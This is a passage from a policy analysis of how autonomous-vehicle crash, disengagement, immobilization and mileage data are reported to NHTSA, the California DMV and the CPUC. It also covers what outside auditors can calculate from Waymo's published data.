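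Level 2 crashes whose most serious outcome was a tow are also no longer reportable, nor are minor ADS crashes in which another vehicle struck the automated one. NHTSA wanted to filter out cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated vehicle, the most common kind of ADS crash. Among the 736 crashes in the IIHS study of Level 4 vehicles by Teoh and colleagues, the automated vehicle was stopped in 429 and was the striking vehicle in only 68. Some of the crashes in which it was not the striking vehicle caused more than $1,000 of damage and would still be reportable, but the new rule must considerably reduce the number of light rear-end crashes on record.

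State officials objected. The Virginia Department of Transportation (2026) cited a 2021 study that found other drivers hit ADS vehicles from behind at five times the national rate, and argued that light rear-end collisions are an early sign of abrupt braking. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) added that an ADS that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a detection fault even if the other driver caused the crash. NHTSA answered that, after reading thousands of reports, it finds "fender benders" less likely to yield anything it can act on, and that companies must still report serious crashes. That is a fair answer from an agency looking for defects, but auditors who want to know whether robotaxis brake in ways that surprise other drivers have lost some of the best public evidence.

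AAMVA overstated the loss, however. It said a monthly report is due only if damage exceeds $1,000 and the ADS vehicle crashed alone or did the striking, but under the order either condition is enough. It also welcomed the tow-away trigger for ADS crashes as new, though the order had included one since 2021, and asked for an operational design domain field, which the form already has. The order may be hard to follow, since an association of vehicle registration officials misread it three times in two pages.

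### From crash reports to a recall

Crash reports can lead NHTSA to investigate a developer. On May 6, 2026, the agency opened an investigation into the ADS of Avride, whose automated cars carry passengers in Dallas through the Uber app. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), gives the crash reports as the reason and counts no incidents from consumer complaints or any other source. It lists 18 reports by number, so anyone can look them up in the public files. Three are successive versions of one report, which leaves 16 crashes, all in Dallas or Austin, with one alleged minor injury.

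Together, these crashes formed a pattern, though few would have attracted much attention alone. Avride's cars had changed lanes into vehicles beside them, failed to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA's investigators also watched video of every crash; the public files do not include this video. In all 16 crashes, the ADS was driving with a human supervisor in the driver's seat who did not prevent the collision.

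NHTSA did not need Avride's mileage to see the problem, because a car that steers into the vehicle next to it has something wrong with it however far it has driven. Without the mileage, though, sixteen crashes in a fleet of about 200 cars could be a high rate or a low one.

On June 26 the agency sent Avride a formal request for information. Avride re-examined the crashes along with its records of disengagements and near misses, and replied on August 7. Six days later its safety staff identified a defect in which the ADS could move into the next lane without leaving a safe margin, and with so little warning that the supervisor might not have time to react. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), which Avride submitted on August 19, covers 223 vehicles. The agency acknowledged the recall a week later in a letter, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026).

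Avride released the main software fixes between January 5 and March 26, and every car had them by April 27, nine days before the investigation opened, so the investigation did not prompt them. It did lead to a formal finding of a defect and a public account of it. Avride also began installing a further update that warns the supervisor of a possible sideways collision, and 60 percent of the fleet had it by August 8. The files do not show whether the duty to report each crash sped up the earlier fixes, and Avride would have known about its own crashes without that duty.

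Avride's recall report gives the number of incidents that NHTSA cited as 21, but the agency's opening document lists 16, and neither document explains the difference. The recall also covers only sideways movements, although NHTSA had been equally interested in cars that hit stationary objects or failed to slow down. To judge whether the fixes worked, an outsider could search later crash reports for further sideways collisions, but would need Avride's mileage to interpret a drop in their number.

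### Turning the reports into a crash rate

The IIHS researchers wanted to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers, which NHTSA had not designed the order to support. They started with the reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, all of which predate the third amendment, and most of their work consisted of excluding reports.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 incidents after merging duplicates. IIHS excluded 25 percent of its incidents because they happened off public roads, a human was driving, or they were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Excluding the same share would leave the auditor with 750. IIHS then judged 78 percent of its remaining crashes to be less severe than those people report to the police. Removing that share too would leave 165. Comparing the original 1,000 with police figures for human drivers would make the automated vehicles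 look about six times worse than comparing the 165 would.

The study's researchers started with 1,692 records and judged 159 crashes possibly serious enough for a police report. They were confident about 80 and unsure about 79, and they counted both groups to avoid making the technology look safer than it was.

As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked at whether the federal form mentioned any police involvement. It did for 68 percent of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42 percent of the doubtful ones and 16 percent of those they had excluded. They took this as a sign that their count of 159 was, if anything, too high. That conclusion seems too generous, because 16 percent of the large excluded group is about 92 crashes, and the three groups together contain roughly 180 crashes with some police involvement, which is more than 159. The police may take more interest in a robotaxi than in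 an ordinary car, though.

To calculate a crash rate, the researchers used only Waymo's 64 crashes with nobody at the wheel. The mileage came from Waymo's own published figures. For human drivers, they used police-reported crashes from Arizona, California and Texas, and traffic estimates from the Federal Highway Administration. They left freeways out of the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on freeways at the time.

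| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers', with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower, based on 14 crashes. In another seven crashes, the company reported an injury of unknown severity or did not know whether anyone was hurt. Even with those seven added, the rate would be 0.42 per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

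The overall human rate in the table gives heavy weight to Los Angeles, where people drive a great deal and Waymo had driven little. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives about 3.84 crashes per million miles and a reduction of 67 percent, which is almost the same result. The San Francisco comparison is a bigger problem because the study's urban area includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate. The human rate for that area, 2.40, is less than half the 5.86 that Chen and colleagues at Waymo calculated for San Francisco County. The two figures may also differ in method, but if the county figure is more accurate, Waymo's advantage in the city is much larger than the 35 percent that IIHS reported.

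The human data for Phoenix also have oddities. The official traffic estimate for the area fell by 18 percent in 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, so the human crash rate jumped. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in the state's reporting. Arizona also requires a police report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in the other two states, which raises the human count. The researchers repeated their analysis with different assumptions, and neither point changed their conclusions.

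No one outside Waymo checked its mileage for this study, but only a large error would change the overall result. Human drivers would have about 203 crashes of this severity in 50 million miles. For Waymo to be no safer, it would have to have left 139 such crashes out of its federal reports or driven only about a third of the miles it published. Errors that large are implausible, but smaller ones could easily change the results for a single city or type of crash.

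The results by crash type are based on small numbers of crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that figure comes from two crashes. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, though the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. This seems to conflict with Virginia's claim that ADS vehicles are hit from behind at five times the normal rate, but that claim came from a study of earlier vehicles, and IIHS had excluded the lightest bumps. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and its rate for these could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to more than three times that rate.

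The findings apply to Waymo vehicles operating without a driver in four areas through the end of 2024. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called Waymo's vehicles safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the federal data were not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### The 2026 renewal

A federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to collect this kind of information, and companies need not answer a request that lacks a valid approval number. OMB last approved the crash reports on March 6, 2023, for three years. On March 4, 2026, NHTSA asked for an extension in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). By May 26 it was asking for a "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. At least one company,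 Avride, was still filing reports in April. It is unclear whether a company could legally have refused to file during such a lapse.

The agency received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from one person. Most supported it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work.

The most important request was for mileage, which IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to collect every month, by location, for whole fleets. It also wanted one record per crash, a ban on blacking out entire narratives, and a field for who or what was driving at impact. Virginia's transport department limited its mileage request to commercial ADS operators, and conceded that manufacturers of privately owned cars with Level 2 driver assistance may know little about how customers use them. An operator that owns its robotaxis already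 tracks every mile. Virginia also wanted exact dates and places for crashes in the state, because it needs them to match federal reports to police records and find crashes that companies did not report.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers, mainly asked NHTSA to stop requiring reports on Level 2 driver assistance, arguing that a human remains responsible for the driving and that the agency has other sources of information on defects. The group noted that Level 2 features were available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, up from about a quarter in 2021. The order would therefore soon cover most new cars, and the group argued that NHTSA should impose such a regime only through formal rulemaking. It also asked NHTSA to shorten the engagement window from 30 seconds to five, as in UN Regulation 171.

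The Alliance also said NHTSA had understated the burden. The agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports a year and allows two hours for each first report, or roughly 7,400 hours in total. But carmakers must also examine crashes that turn out not to be reportable, and from 2018 to 2022 the industry received about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year under an older reporting rule. If screening each claim took ten minutes, which is only an illustrative guess, that would add 3,000 hours a year. Many of the claims involve cars without these features, but the complaint has some substance. NHTSA kept its estimates and replied that many reports are straightforward and that companies are getting better at filing them.

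The agency also rejected nearly all the other proposed changes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism", not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. The agency said that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. It kept Level 2 systems in the order because reports on them had contributed to many investigations. It kept the 30-second window because drivers can be confused about who is in control after a handover, and because changing it would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

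The reply on mileage is only partly convincing. The Avride case supports it, since a pattern of similar crashes was enough to start an investigation. But some defects show up only as a high crash rate, and without mileage data NHTSA would have no reason to open an investigation in which it could ask for them. Requiring mileage only from ADS companies would also add little to the reporting burden. NHTSA expects 67 of them to file reports. If each reported its mileage monthly and spent as long on it as on a crash report, the total would be about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 percent of the present burden. The Alliance complained that the data are of limited use without mileage, but did not ask for companies to supply it.

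NHTSA also declined to require independent verification of the reports. It said that it already compares them with police records, news stories and consumer complaints. It also wants to hear of crashes while the evidence is fresh, and a check before filing would slow that down. The delay is a good argument against the real-time checks that some commenters had proposed, but a much weaker one against an audit that samples a company's records a year later to look for crashes that should have been reported, since that audit would not delay any reports.

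The public could send OMB comments on the renewal until late June. No decision from OMB is known as of early December 2026.

NHTSA has also been planning to turn the order into a permanent regulation, under the number RIN 2127-AM63. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a law firm alert written when the order was due to expire in April 2026, said a proposal was expected that November. The third amendment has since extended the order to April 2028, and in May 2026 the agency still described the regulation as planned. No proposed text is known to have appeared. When one does, companies and researchers will be able to argue again about mileage and Level 2, and NHTSA has said it will reconsider the 30-second window. The separate rulemaking on ADS performance in the Office of Management and Budget's agenda could also include a mileage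 requirement. If neither rule is in force by April 2028 and NHTSA does not extend the order again, companies will no longer have to file these reports.

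## Disengagement and collision reports in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to report the mileage that NHTSA declined to collect. It can do so because companies need a DMV permit to run automated vehicles on the state's public roads. Most of the country's reported ADS crashes also happened in California. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, counts 1,352 federally reported crashes there since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas.

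A company starts with a permit to test with a trained driver behind the wheel, who watches the road and can take over. A driverless testing permit lets it test without that driver, though it still may not charge passengers. A deployment permit lets it sell rides or offer its vehicles commercially in other ways. California has allowed testing with a driver since 2014 and driverless testing and deployment since 2018. In June 2026, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. By then, six had received driverless testing permits and three had received permits to deploy without a driver, though one of those three, Cruise, no longer has its permit.

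### What companies filed until 2026

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a switch out of automated driving because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Taking the wheel to park at the depot did not count. For vehicles with nobody at the wheel, the definition covered any occasion when safety required the system to be turned off.

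Companies with either kind of testing permit reported their disengagements once a year on form OL 311R. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether a driver was present, who or what initiated it, and a plain-language account of the cause. They also listed the miles each vehicle had driven in automated mode each month. The reports covered December 1 to November 30 and were due on January 1, and the DMV then published them. A company's first report ran to November 30 of the year after it received its permit, so a company that received one in January 2023 did not have to report disengagements until January 2025.

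Collision reports were due sooner than disengagement reports. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required a company with a testing permit to send form OL 316 to the DMV within 10 days of any collision that caused injury, death or damage, even a scratched bumper. The company had to name the people involved and describe fully how the collision happened.

Companies did not have to report disengagements or collisions for vehicles operating under a deployment permit. According to the California Assembly paper, they still sent the DMV crash data from those vehicles, but not disengagement data. The disengagement reports therefore leave out a great deal of driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and September 2025, and none of the miles driven under its deployment permit are included.

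The last annual release was California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which covers December 2024 to November 2025. Of the more than 9 million test miles, 4.192 million were driverless. The DMV gives no total for disengagements in the announcement and cautions that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies."

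### Two fleets with the same software

Ranking companies by test miles per disengagement can be badly misleading, because the result depends partly on where each company tests. Suppose two fleets run identical software, which fails once every 10,000 miles on freeways and ten times every 10,000 miles on city streets. Each fleet drives 100,000 miles. Fleet A drives 90% of its miles on freeways, so its drivers have to deal with 9 + 10 = 19 failures. Fleet B drives 90% of its miles in the city, so its drivers have to deal with 1 + 90 = 91. Fleet A looks almost five times better only because it drove more on easier roads.

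Fleet B also tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, while Fleet A's drivers wait until they are sure they need to. For every real failure, Fleet B's drivers take over two more times when the software would have handled the situation, which brings their total to 273 takeovers.

The old rule let companies decide which takeovers safety "required". Fleet B reports every takeover. Fleet A replays each one in a simulator and reports only the five in which the simulated car would have hit something.

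| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Real software failures | 19 | 91 |
| Takeovers by test drivers | 19 | 273 |
| Disengagements reported | 5 | 273 |
| Miles per reported disengagement | 20,000 | 366 |

Fleet A's disengagement rate looks about 55 times better than Fleet B's, even though both use the same software. Fleet A's approach is also more dangerous, because a test driver who waits to be sure before taking over will sometimes wait too long. Any regulator or investor who rewards a low disengagement rate encourages drivers to wait.

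The disengagement rate is less misleading for a single company that keeps the same routes, instructions and definitions from year to year. A falling rate would then be a sign of progress, and it would appear long before the fleet had driven far enough to produce a useful crash rate. But companies move to harder roads as their systems improve, which can push the rate up. Outsiders also could not check whether a company had changed its instructions to test drivers, because the form did not cover them.

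### What researchers found in the reports

The study by Banerjee and colleagues, which compared test vehicles with human drivers, also examined why the vehicles disengaged. It used California reports from 2014 to 2017, which listed 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes over about 1.1 million miles, or one disengagement every 210 miles and 127 for every crash. Using the companies' own descriptions, the researchers traced 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine-learning parts of the system, which perceive the road and decide what to do. These causes are probably the study's most useful finding. The ratio of disengagements to crashes depends on how readily test drivers took over, so it cannot show how many crashes they prevented.

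*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* used collision reports to break 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 into ordered events, such as slowing, stopping and disengaging. The ADS had been driving before every crash. The most typical pattern was a collision after the automated vehicle had stopped. A disengagement occurred in 24 percent of the sequences, or about 40 crashes, and was immediately followed by the collision 68 percent of the time.

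The sample contains only crashes, so it omits every takeover that prevented one and cannot show that test drivers usually take over too late. An auditor who counted only crashes in which the vehicle was in automated mode at impact would miss many of those 40. The 30-second window in the federal order addresses this problem.

Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a later study of intersection crashes, which the California Assembly paper cites. The human drivers behind may have been following too closely, or the automated vehicles may have braked unexpectedly. The old collision form gave only the company's account of the cause, and no old report recorded hard braking that did not end in a crash.

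Yearly disengagement counts also give a test driver's cautious tap on the brake the same weight as a system shutdown followed by a crash. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. A diagnostic function had apparently flagged a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the vehicle's location.

### The rules adopted in April 2026

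The DMV replaced this system on April 28, 2026. The new rules end disengagement reports and introduce several narrower reports. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules as the most comprehensive in the nation. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* sets out the duties of test fleets, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the duties of fleets in commercial service.

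| Report | Test fleets | Deployed fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | On the federal deadlines | On the federal deadlines |
| Driving-task system failures | Monthly, if a test driver is aboard | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilizations | Monthly, if driverless | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No report |
| Miles in automated mode | Monthly, for each vehicle | Quarterly, for each vehicle |
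| Police notices of noncompliance | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if urgent | Within 72 hours of receipt, or 24 if urgent |

Test fleets' reporting duties, except those for collisions and police notices, began 120 days after the rules took effect, which works out to August 26, 2026. Deployed fleets had to start reporting with the first full calendar quarter, July to September. The DMV abolished the old annual report before the one covering December 2025 onward was due in January 2027. Unless companies filed voluntarily, the public record of test driving therefore has a gap of almost nine months, covered by neither disengagement reports nor the reports that replaced them.

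The closest successor to the disengagement is the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that stops the ADS from driving reliably. A company must report each case in which a test driver took over because of such a failure, including the time, a location accurate to about 11 meters, and a plain-language account of the cause. This applies regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover.

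In the invented example, that would stop Fleet A from discarding 14 of its 19 failures and Fleet B from reporting its drivers' 182 precautionary takeovers. The gap between the fleets would shrink from 55-fold to the fivefold difference caused by their routes.

**Immobilizations** are cases in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report gives the location, how long the vehicle stood there, and how it was moved. It also records whether the vehicle blocked an emergency vehicle, stood on rail tracks, or was one of several from the same company stuck within 50 meters of each other.

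Under the new rule's definition, a vehicle does not count as immobilized if it eventually drives on by itself or with advice from a remote assistant, even after a long stop. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's vehicles stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. An auditor relying on the quarterly reports could miss much of a disruption like this.

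A test fleet must report each time the ADS brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows the vehicle by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). Braking that hard is enough to throw a bag off a seat. The company also states what the system was braking for, and one option is "no recognized object." A high share of such reports would suggest that the vehicles brake for things that aren't there.

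The duty to report hard braking applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more, which excludes many city streets. It also ends when a fleet enters commercial service, which seems odd. NHTSA investigated Cruise over hard braking that had led to rear-end collisions, and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. If an update caused the same fault in a commercial robotaxi fleet, the company would not have to report the braking to California, only any collisions that met the reporting threshold.

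The DMV now requires companies to submit a full copy of each federal crash report for California, for both test and deployed fleets. If NHTSA rescinds its reporting order, companies must keep reporting to the state under the order's June 2025 terms. This requirement could become important if the federal order expires in 2028. Companies must also keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before each collision for three years. The DMV can request this data, along with video and the system's braking and steering commands.

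The new collision rule covers more fleets but fewer crashes. The old form covered any damage to a test vehicle. California now uses the federal criteria, so it no longer collects reports of the light rear-end collisions that NHTSA dropped in 2025.

Since July 1, 2026, a police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. The officer records the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the ADS was engaged. These notices give outsiders a record of bad driving, such as passing a stopped school bus, even when no crash occurs.

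The record is weak in some ways. After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to pass on the notice, and the California Assembly paper points out that police have no clear way to check that the company did so. The rules also set no penalty for a notice. A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the department would review each incident, investigate if necessary and decide what the company must do to fix the problem.

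The DMV can also send a company a preliminary notice or a formal request for information about an incident. It can ask for records of every similar incident, along with video, software versions and the steps the company has taken since. These are among the records an independent auditor would most want. A company that doesn't respond risks losing its permit. The DMV can now also impose milder sanctions, such as limits on the company's fleet size, operating area or hours. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the permit, or try to persuade the company to act voluntarily.

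### Why the DMV gave up disengagements

The DMV originally planned to keep disengagement reports, and its April 2025 proposal would have expanded them. The industry collectively opposed this. Companies argued that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all record moments when the ADS stops driving, and that disengagements are the least connected to safety because test drivers often take over for routine reasons. In December 2025, the DMV accepted this argument in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* and removed the requirement from the final rules.

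The invented fleets support much of this case, but California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* overstates it. It says the old rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine ones, whereas the definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. If companies were reporting routine handovers, clearer instructions could have fixed that.

The change also has a drawback that the DMV's explanation does not address. The failures that companies can now most easily leave out are wrong predictions by a system that is working normally, and these are perhaps the most important ones for an auditor. For example, a test vehicle with working sensors and computers might misjudge a cyclist's speed and be about to turn across the cyclist's path when the test driver grabs the wheel. Under the old rule this was plainly a disengagement, because safety required the driver to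 take over. Under the new rule, the company has to decide whether a bad prediction is a "malfunction". The definition includes degraded performance and lists software problems among the causes, so a conscientious company might well report the event, but a less conscientious one could say that nothing had broken.

Companies won several other changes:

- They said that reports of hard braking would fill up with harmless or even sensible maneuvers and mislead the public. The California DMV narrowed the threshold and limited the duty to faster roads, where it considers unexpected braking more likely to cause a collision.
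- They objected to explaining the cause of each braking event and how they had fixed it, which would have required staff to review events by hand. The DMV dropped both requirements and noted that it could still ask about particular incidents.
- They said fixed deadlines for answering the DMV's questions left too little time to investigate. The final rules require an answer within a "reasonable time", though the DMV can set a shorter limit if it suspects an imminent hazard.
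- They wanted the clock on police notices to start when they received a notice, not when an officer issued it. The DMV agreed, and accepted that a company that never receives a notice has not broken the rule.

Companies worried that letting outside experts review their safety cases would expose trade secrets. The department still insisted on allowing these reviews, and replied that the experts would be under contract to keep the secrets confidential.

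Cities also complained that they could not find out how often robotaxis blocked their streets. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority described unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, many of them downtown or on streets with public transit. The immobilization reports address much of that complaint, and they include questions about emergency vehicles and rail tracks, which a city would want to know about. Labor opposition has been broader. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the California Teamsters have vowed legal action against the rules, which also open the state to driverless trucks.

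### What the public will see

The reporting rules do not require the DMV to publish the new reports it receives. It may well publish them anyway, as it did every year with the old disengagement reports, which it was not required to publish under the old rule either. Anyone can also request records under the California Public Records Act. Companies must mark what they consider confidential business information, justify each redaction and supply a redacted version of what they submit, which may be the only version the public gets.

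How much information stays public will depend on what companies claim as trade secrets and how closely the DMV checks those claims. Waymo already sued in 2022 to keep parts of its DMV records from release. Total mileage would be hard to defend as a trade secret because Waymo publishes its own, but companies have a stronger case for withholding a crash narrative that explains how the software makes decisions.

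The rules also provide for privately owned automated cars, for which manufacturers do not have to report the time, place or vehicle identification number of an immobilization or system failure. The exemption keeps owners' movements out of state records, but it would also prevent an auditor from finding out whether failures cluster at one intersection or in one car.

### Reports to the Public Utilities Commission

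In California, a robotaxi company needs permission from the DMV to operate its vehicles on the road and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger carriers, to charge fares. The DMV's new rules do not change the CPUC's requirements.

Operators file quarterly reports with the commission under a 2020 decision. The reports mostly cover where trips begin and end, how far the vehicles travel with and without passengers, and how well the service serves people who use wheelchairs. CPUC's *CPED Staff Proposal* recommends extending these reports to companies in the commission's pilot programs and having operators report within 10 days any collision involving damage, injury or death, using a form modeled on the DMV's old one. That would preserve reports of minor collisions that the DMV no longer collects.

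The trip reports could fill a gap in the DMV's data. The DMV does not ask how many miles were driven with passengers, and an auditor needs that figure to compare injuries in robotaxis with those in ordinary cars. According to the California Assembly paper, only 32.3 million of Waymo's 61.5 million miles were with passengers.

San Francisco's 2023 complaint was part of a dispute at the commission over how much information outsiders could get. The county's transportation authority had asked the commission to refuse Waymo permission to operate commercially throughout the city. Its evidence came from 911 calls, social media and the press. It argued that the known incidents were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around to notice a stopped car, and because many people would not think to call 911. The operators could have settled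 the question with their own logs. According to the Assembly paper, even the DMV knew of immobilizations only through social media and news reports.

Releasing trip records could compromise passengers' privacy, and a rival could use them to find the most profitable neighborhoods. Operators have weaker grounds for withholding a list of the places where empty robotaxis blocked the street, because neither concern applies much to it.

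### What an auditor can now calculate

If the DMV releases the mileage and collision reports, an outside auditor could calculate a crash rate for every company driving in California, which has never been possible for most of them. The auditor could also calculate immobilizations per million miles, find the streets where they happen, and see how many blocked an emergency vehicle. Because companies report mileage for each vehicle, a few cars with unusually many crashes would stand out.

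The rates will be much less useful for small fleets. Before moving from one permit to the next, a company must normally test a car for 50,000 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would have an 82 percent chance of completing its 50,000 miles without a crash of the kind the study counted. A truck, which must cover 500,000 miles at each stage, would still have a 13 percent chance. A clean record at this stage is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the DMV has to rely on the rest of the application.

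Comparisons with human drivers will remain rough, because the mileage reports do not show where or when the vehicles drove. Hard-braking rates are also difficult to compare across fleets, because companies report events only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more but report mileage for all roads. A fleet that tests mainly on freeways could therefore show more events per mile than one that brakes hard just as often per mile on fast roads but drives mostly on slow ones.

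Outsiders also cannot calculate crash rates for each software version, because the mileage reports do not identify the version. The DMV could request mileage by version when it investigates an incident, but outsiders could not.

An auditor also cannot use the new reports to establish that they are complete, because the DMV has no routine count of near misses, remote-assistance requests or hard stops by commercial robotaxis to check them against. The police notices allow a limited check. A city's police department can keep copies of the notices its officers issue, and an auditor could compare them with those the company forwarded to the DMV. If any were missing, the auditor would have reason to look harder at the reports that only the company can verify.

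## Studies using data that companies chose to share

Waymo voluntarily began publishing its driverless mileage in September 2024, almost two years before California's new rules required commercial fleets to report theirs. The company keeps the figures on a web page called the Safety Impact Data Hub, and most of what outsiders know about the crash rate of any ADS depends on them. In December 2025, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, knew of no other company that had released both crash data and detailed mileage for a deployed ADS fleet.

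### What Waymo releases

Waymo offers four data files for download, which in the latest release run through June 2026.

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| Mileage | Driverless miles in each metropolitan area |
| Crashes | Each federally reported crash, with its federal report number, date, place and type, and whether it caused an injury or set off an airbag |
| Comparisons | Waymo's crash rates, the human benchmarks and confidence intervals, by area, outcome and crash type |
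| Map cells | Waymo's miles, human miles and human crashes in each cell of about half a square mile |

The federal report number is the most useful field in Waymo's data because a researcher can use it to find the same crash in NHTSA's public file and read the company's account of what happened. Waymo also gives the exact date and place, which NHTSA leaves out of its public files, so the researcher can ask the local police for their report.

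The mileage covers only driving with nobody at the wheel, and the map file gives one total per cell for the whole period. An outsider therefore can't tell how many miles were driven at night or with each software version. The files also contain no data on near misses or hard braking.

### Rebuilding a crash rate

To check Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco, an outsider would count the San Francisco rows that Waymo has marked as injury crashes in the crash file, then divide by the 82.4 million miles given in the mileage file. Waymo's published rate of 0.67 per million miles implies a count of about 55.

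The human side takes more work, because the benchmark has to reflect where in the city Waymo drives. For each map cell *i*, the file gives Waymo's miles (*m*), the number of human-driven vehicles in injury crashes (*c*) and the miles that people drove (*v*). The number of injury crashes that human drivers would have had over Waymo's miles is

expected crashes = Σ *mᵢ* × (*cᵢ* / *vᵢ*)

For San Francisco this comes to about 553, or 6.71 per million miles. Waymo's 55 crashes are 90 percent fewer.

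The outsider must also exclude the crashes that Waymo leaves out, which are those in which its vehicle was legally parked or made no contact. Police databases don't count such vehicles as crashed, so excluding them makes the comparison with human drivers fairer. But if a robotaxi brakes hard and two cars collide behind it, the crash can appear in the federal reports and not in Waymo's crash rate. An auditor interested in how robotaxis affect other traffic should count those crashes separately.

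Outside users have already improved the data. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) thanks two of them, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for prompting some of the changes it made in October 2024. Waymo began to count crashes with injuries of unknown severity that month, which added four older crashes to the injury total. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike before the minibike hit a Waymo vehicle. These changes made Waymo's record look slightly worse. Three months later, the company found that its October file had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury.

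Anyone can repeat this exercise and dispute how Waymo classified a crash, but they cannot use the files to check the mileage or find crashes that Waymo never reported to NHTSA. California's new mileage reports will allow a partial check of the mileage if the DMV publishes them.

### From 7.1 million miles to 271 million

Waymo's researchers published their first large comparison in 2024. According to Jang's summary, over 7.1 million driverless miles the fleet had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark.

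Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, extended the comparison in 2025 to 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They sorted crashes into eleven types and compared each with human crashes of the same type. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 percent fewer of these involving an injury (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent) and 91 percent fewer involving an airbag deployment (76 to 98 percent). Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 85 percent less frequent, but there were so few that the interval ran from 39 to 99 percent.

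By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles, including some in Atlanta. Waymo's published percentages imply the counts below. The ranges account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 percent |
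| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 percent |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 percent |

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison in the areas where it operates.

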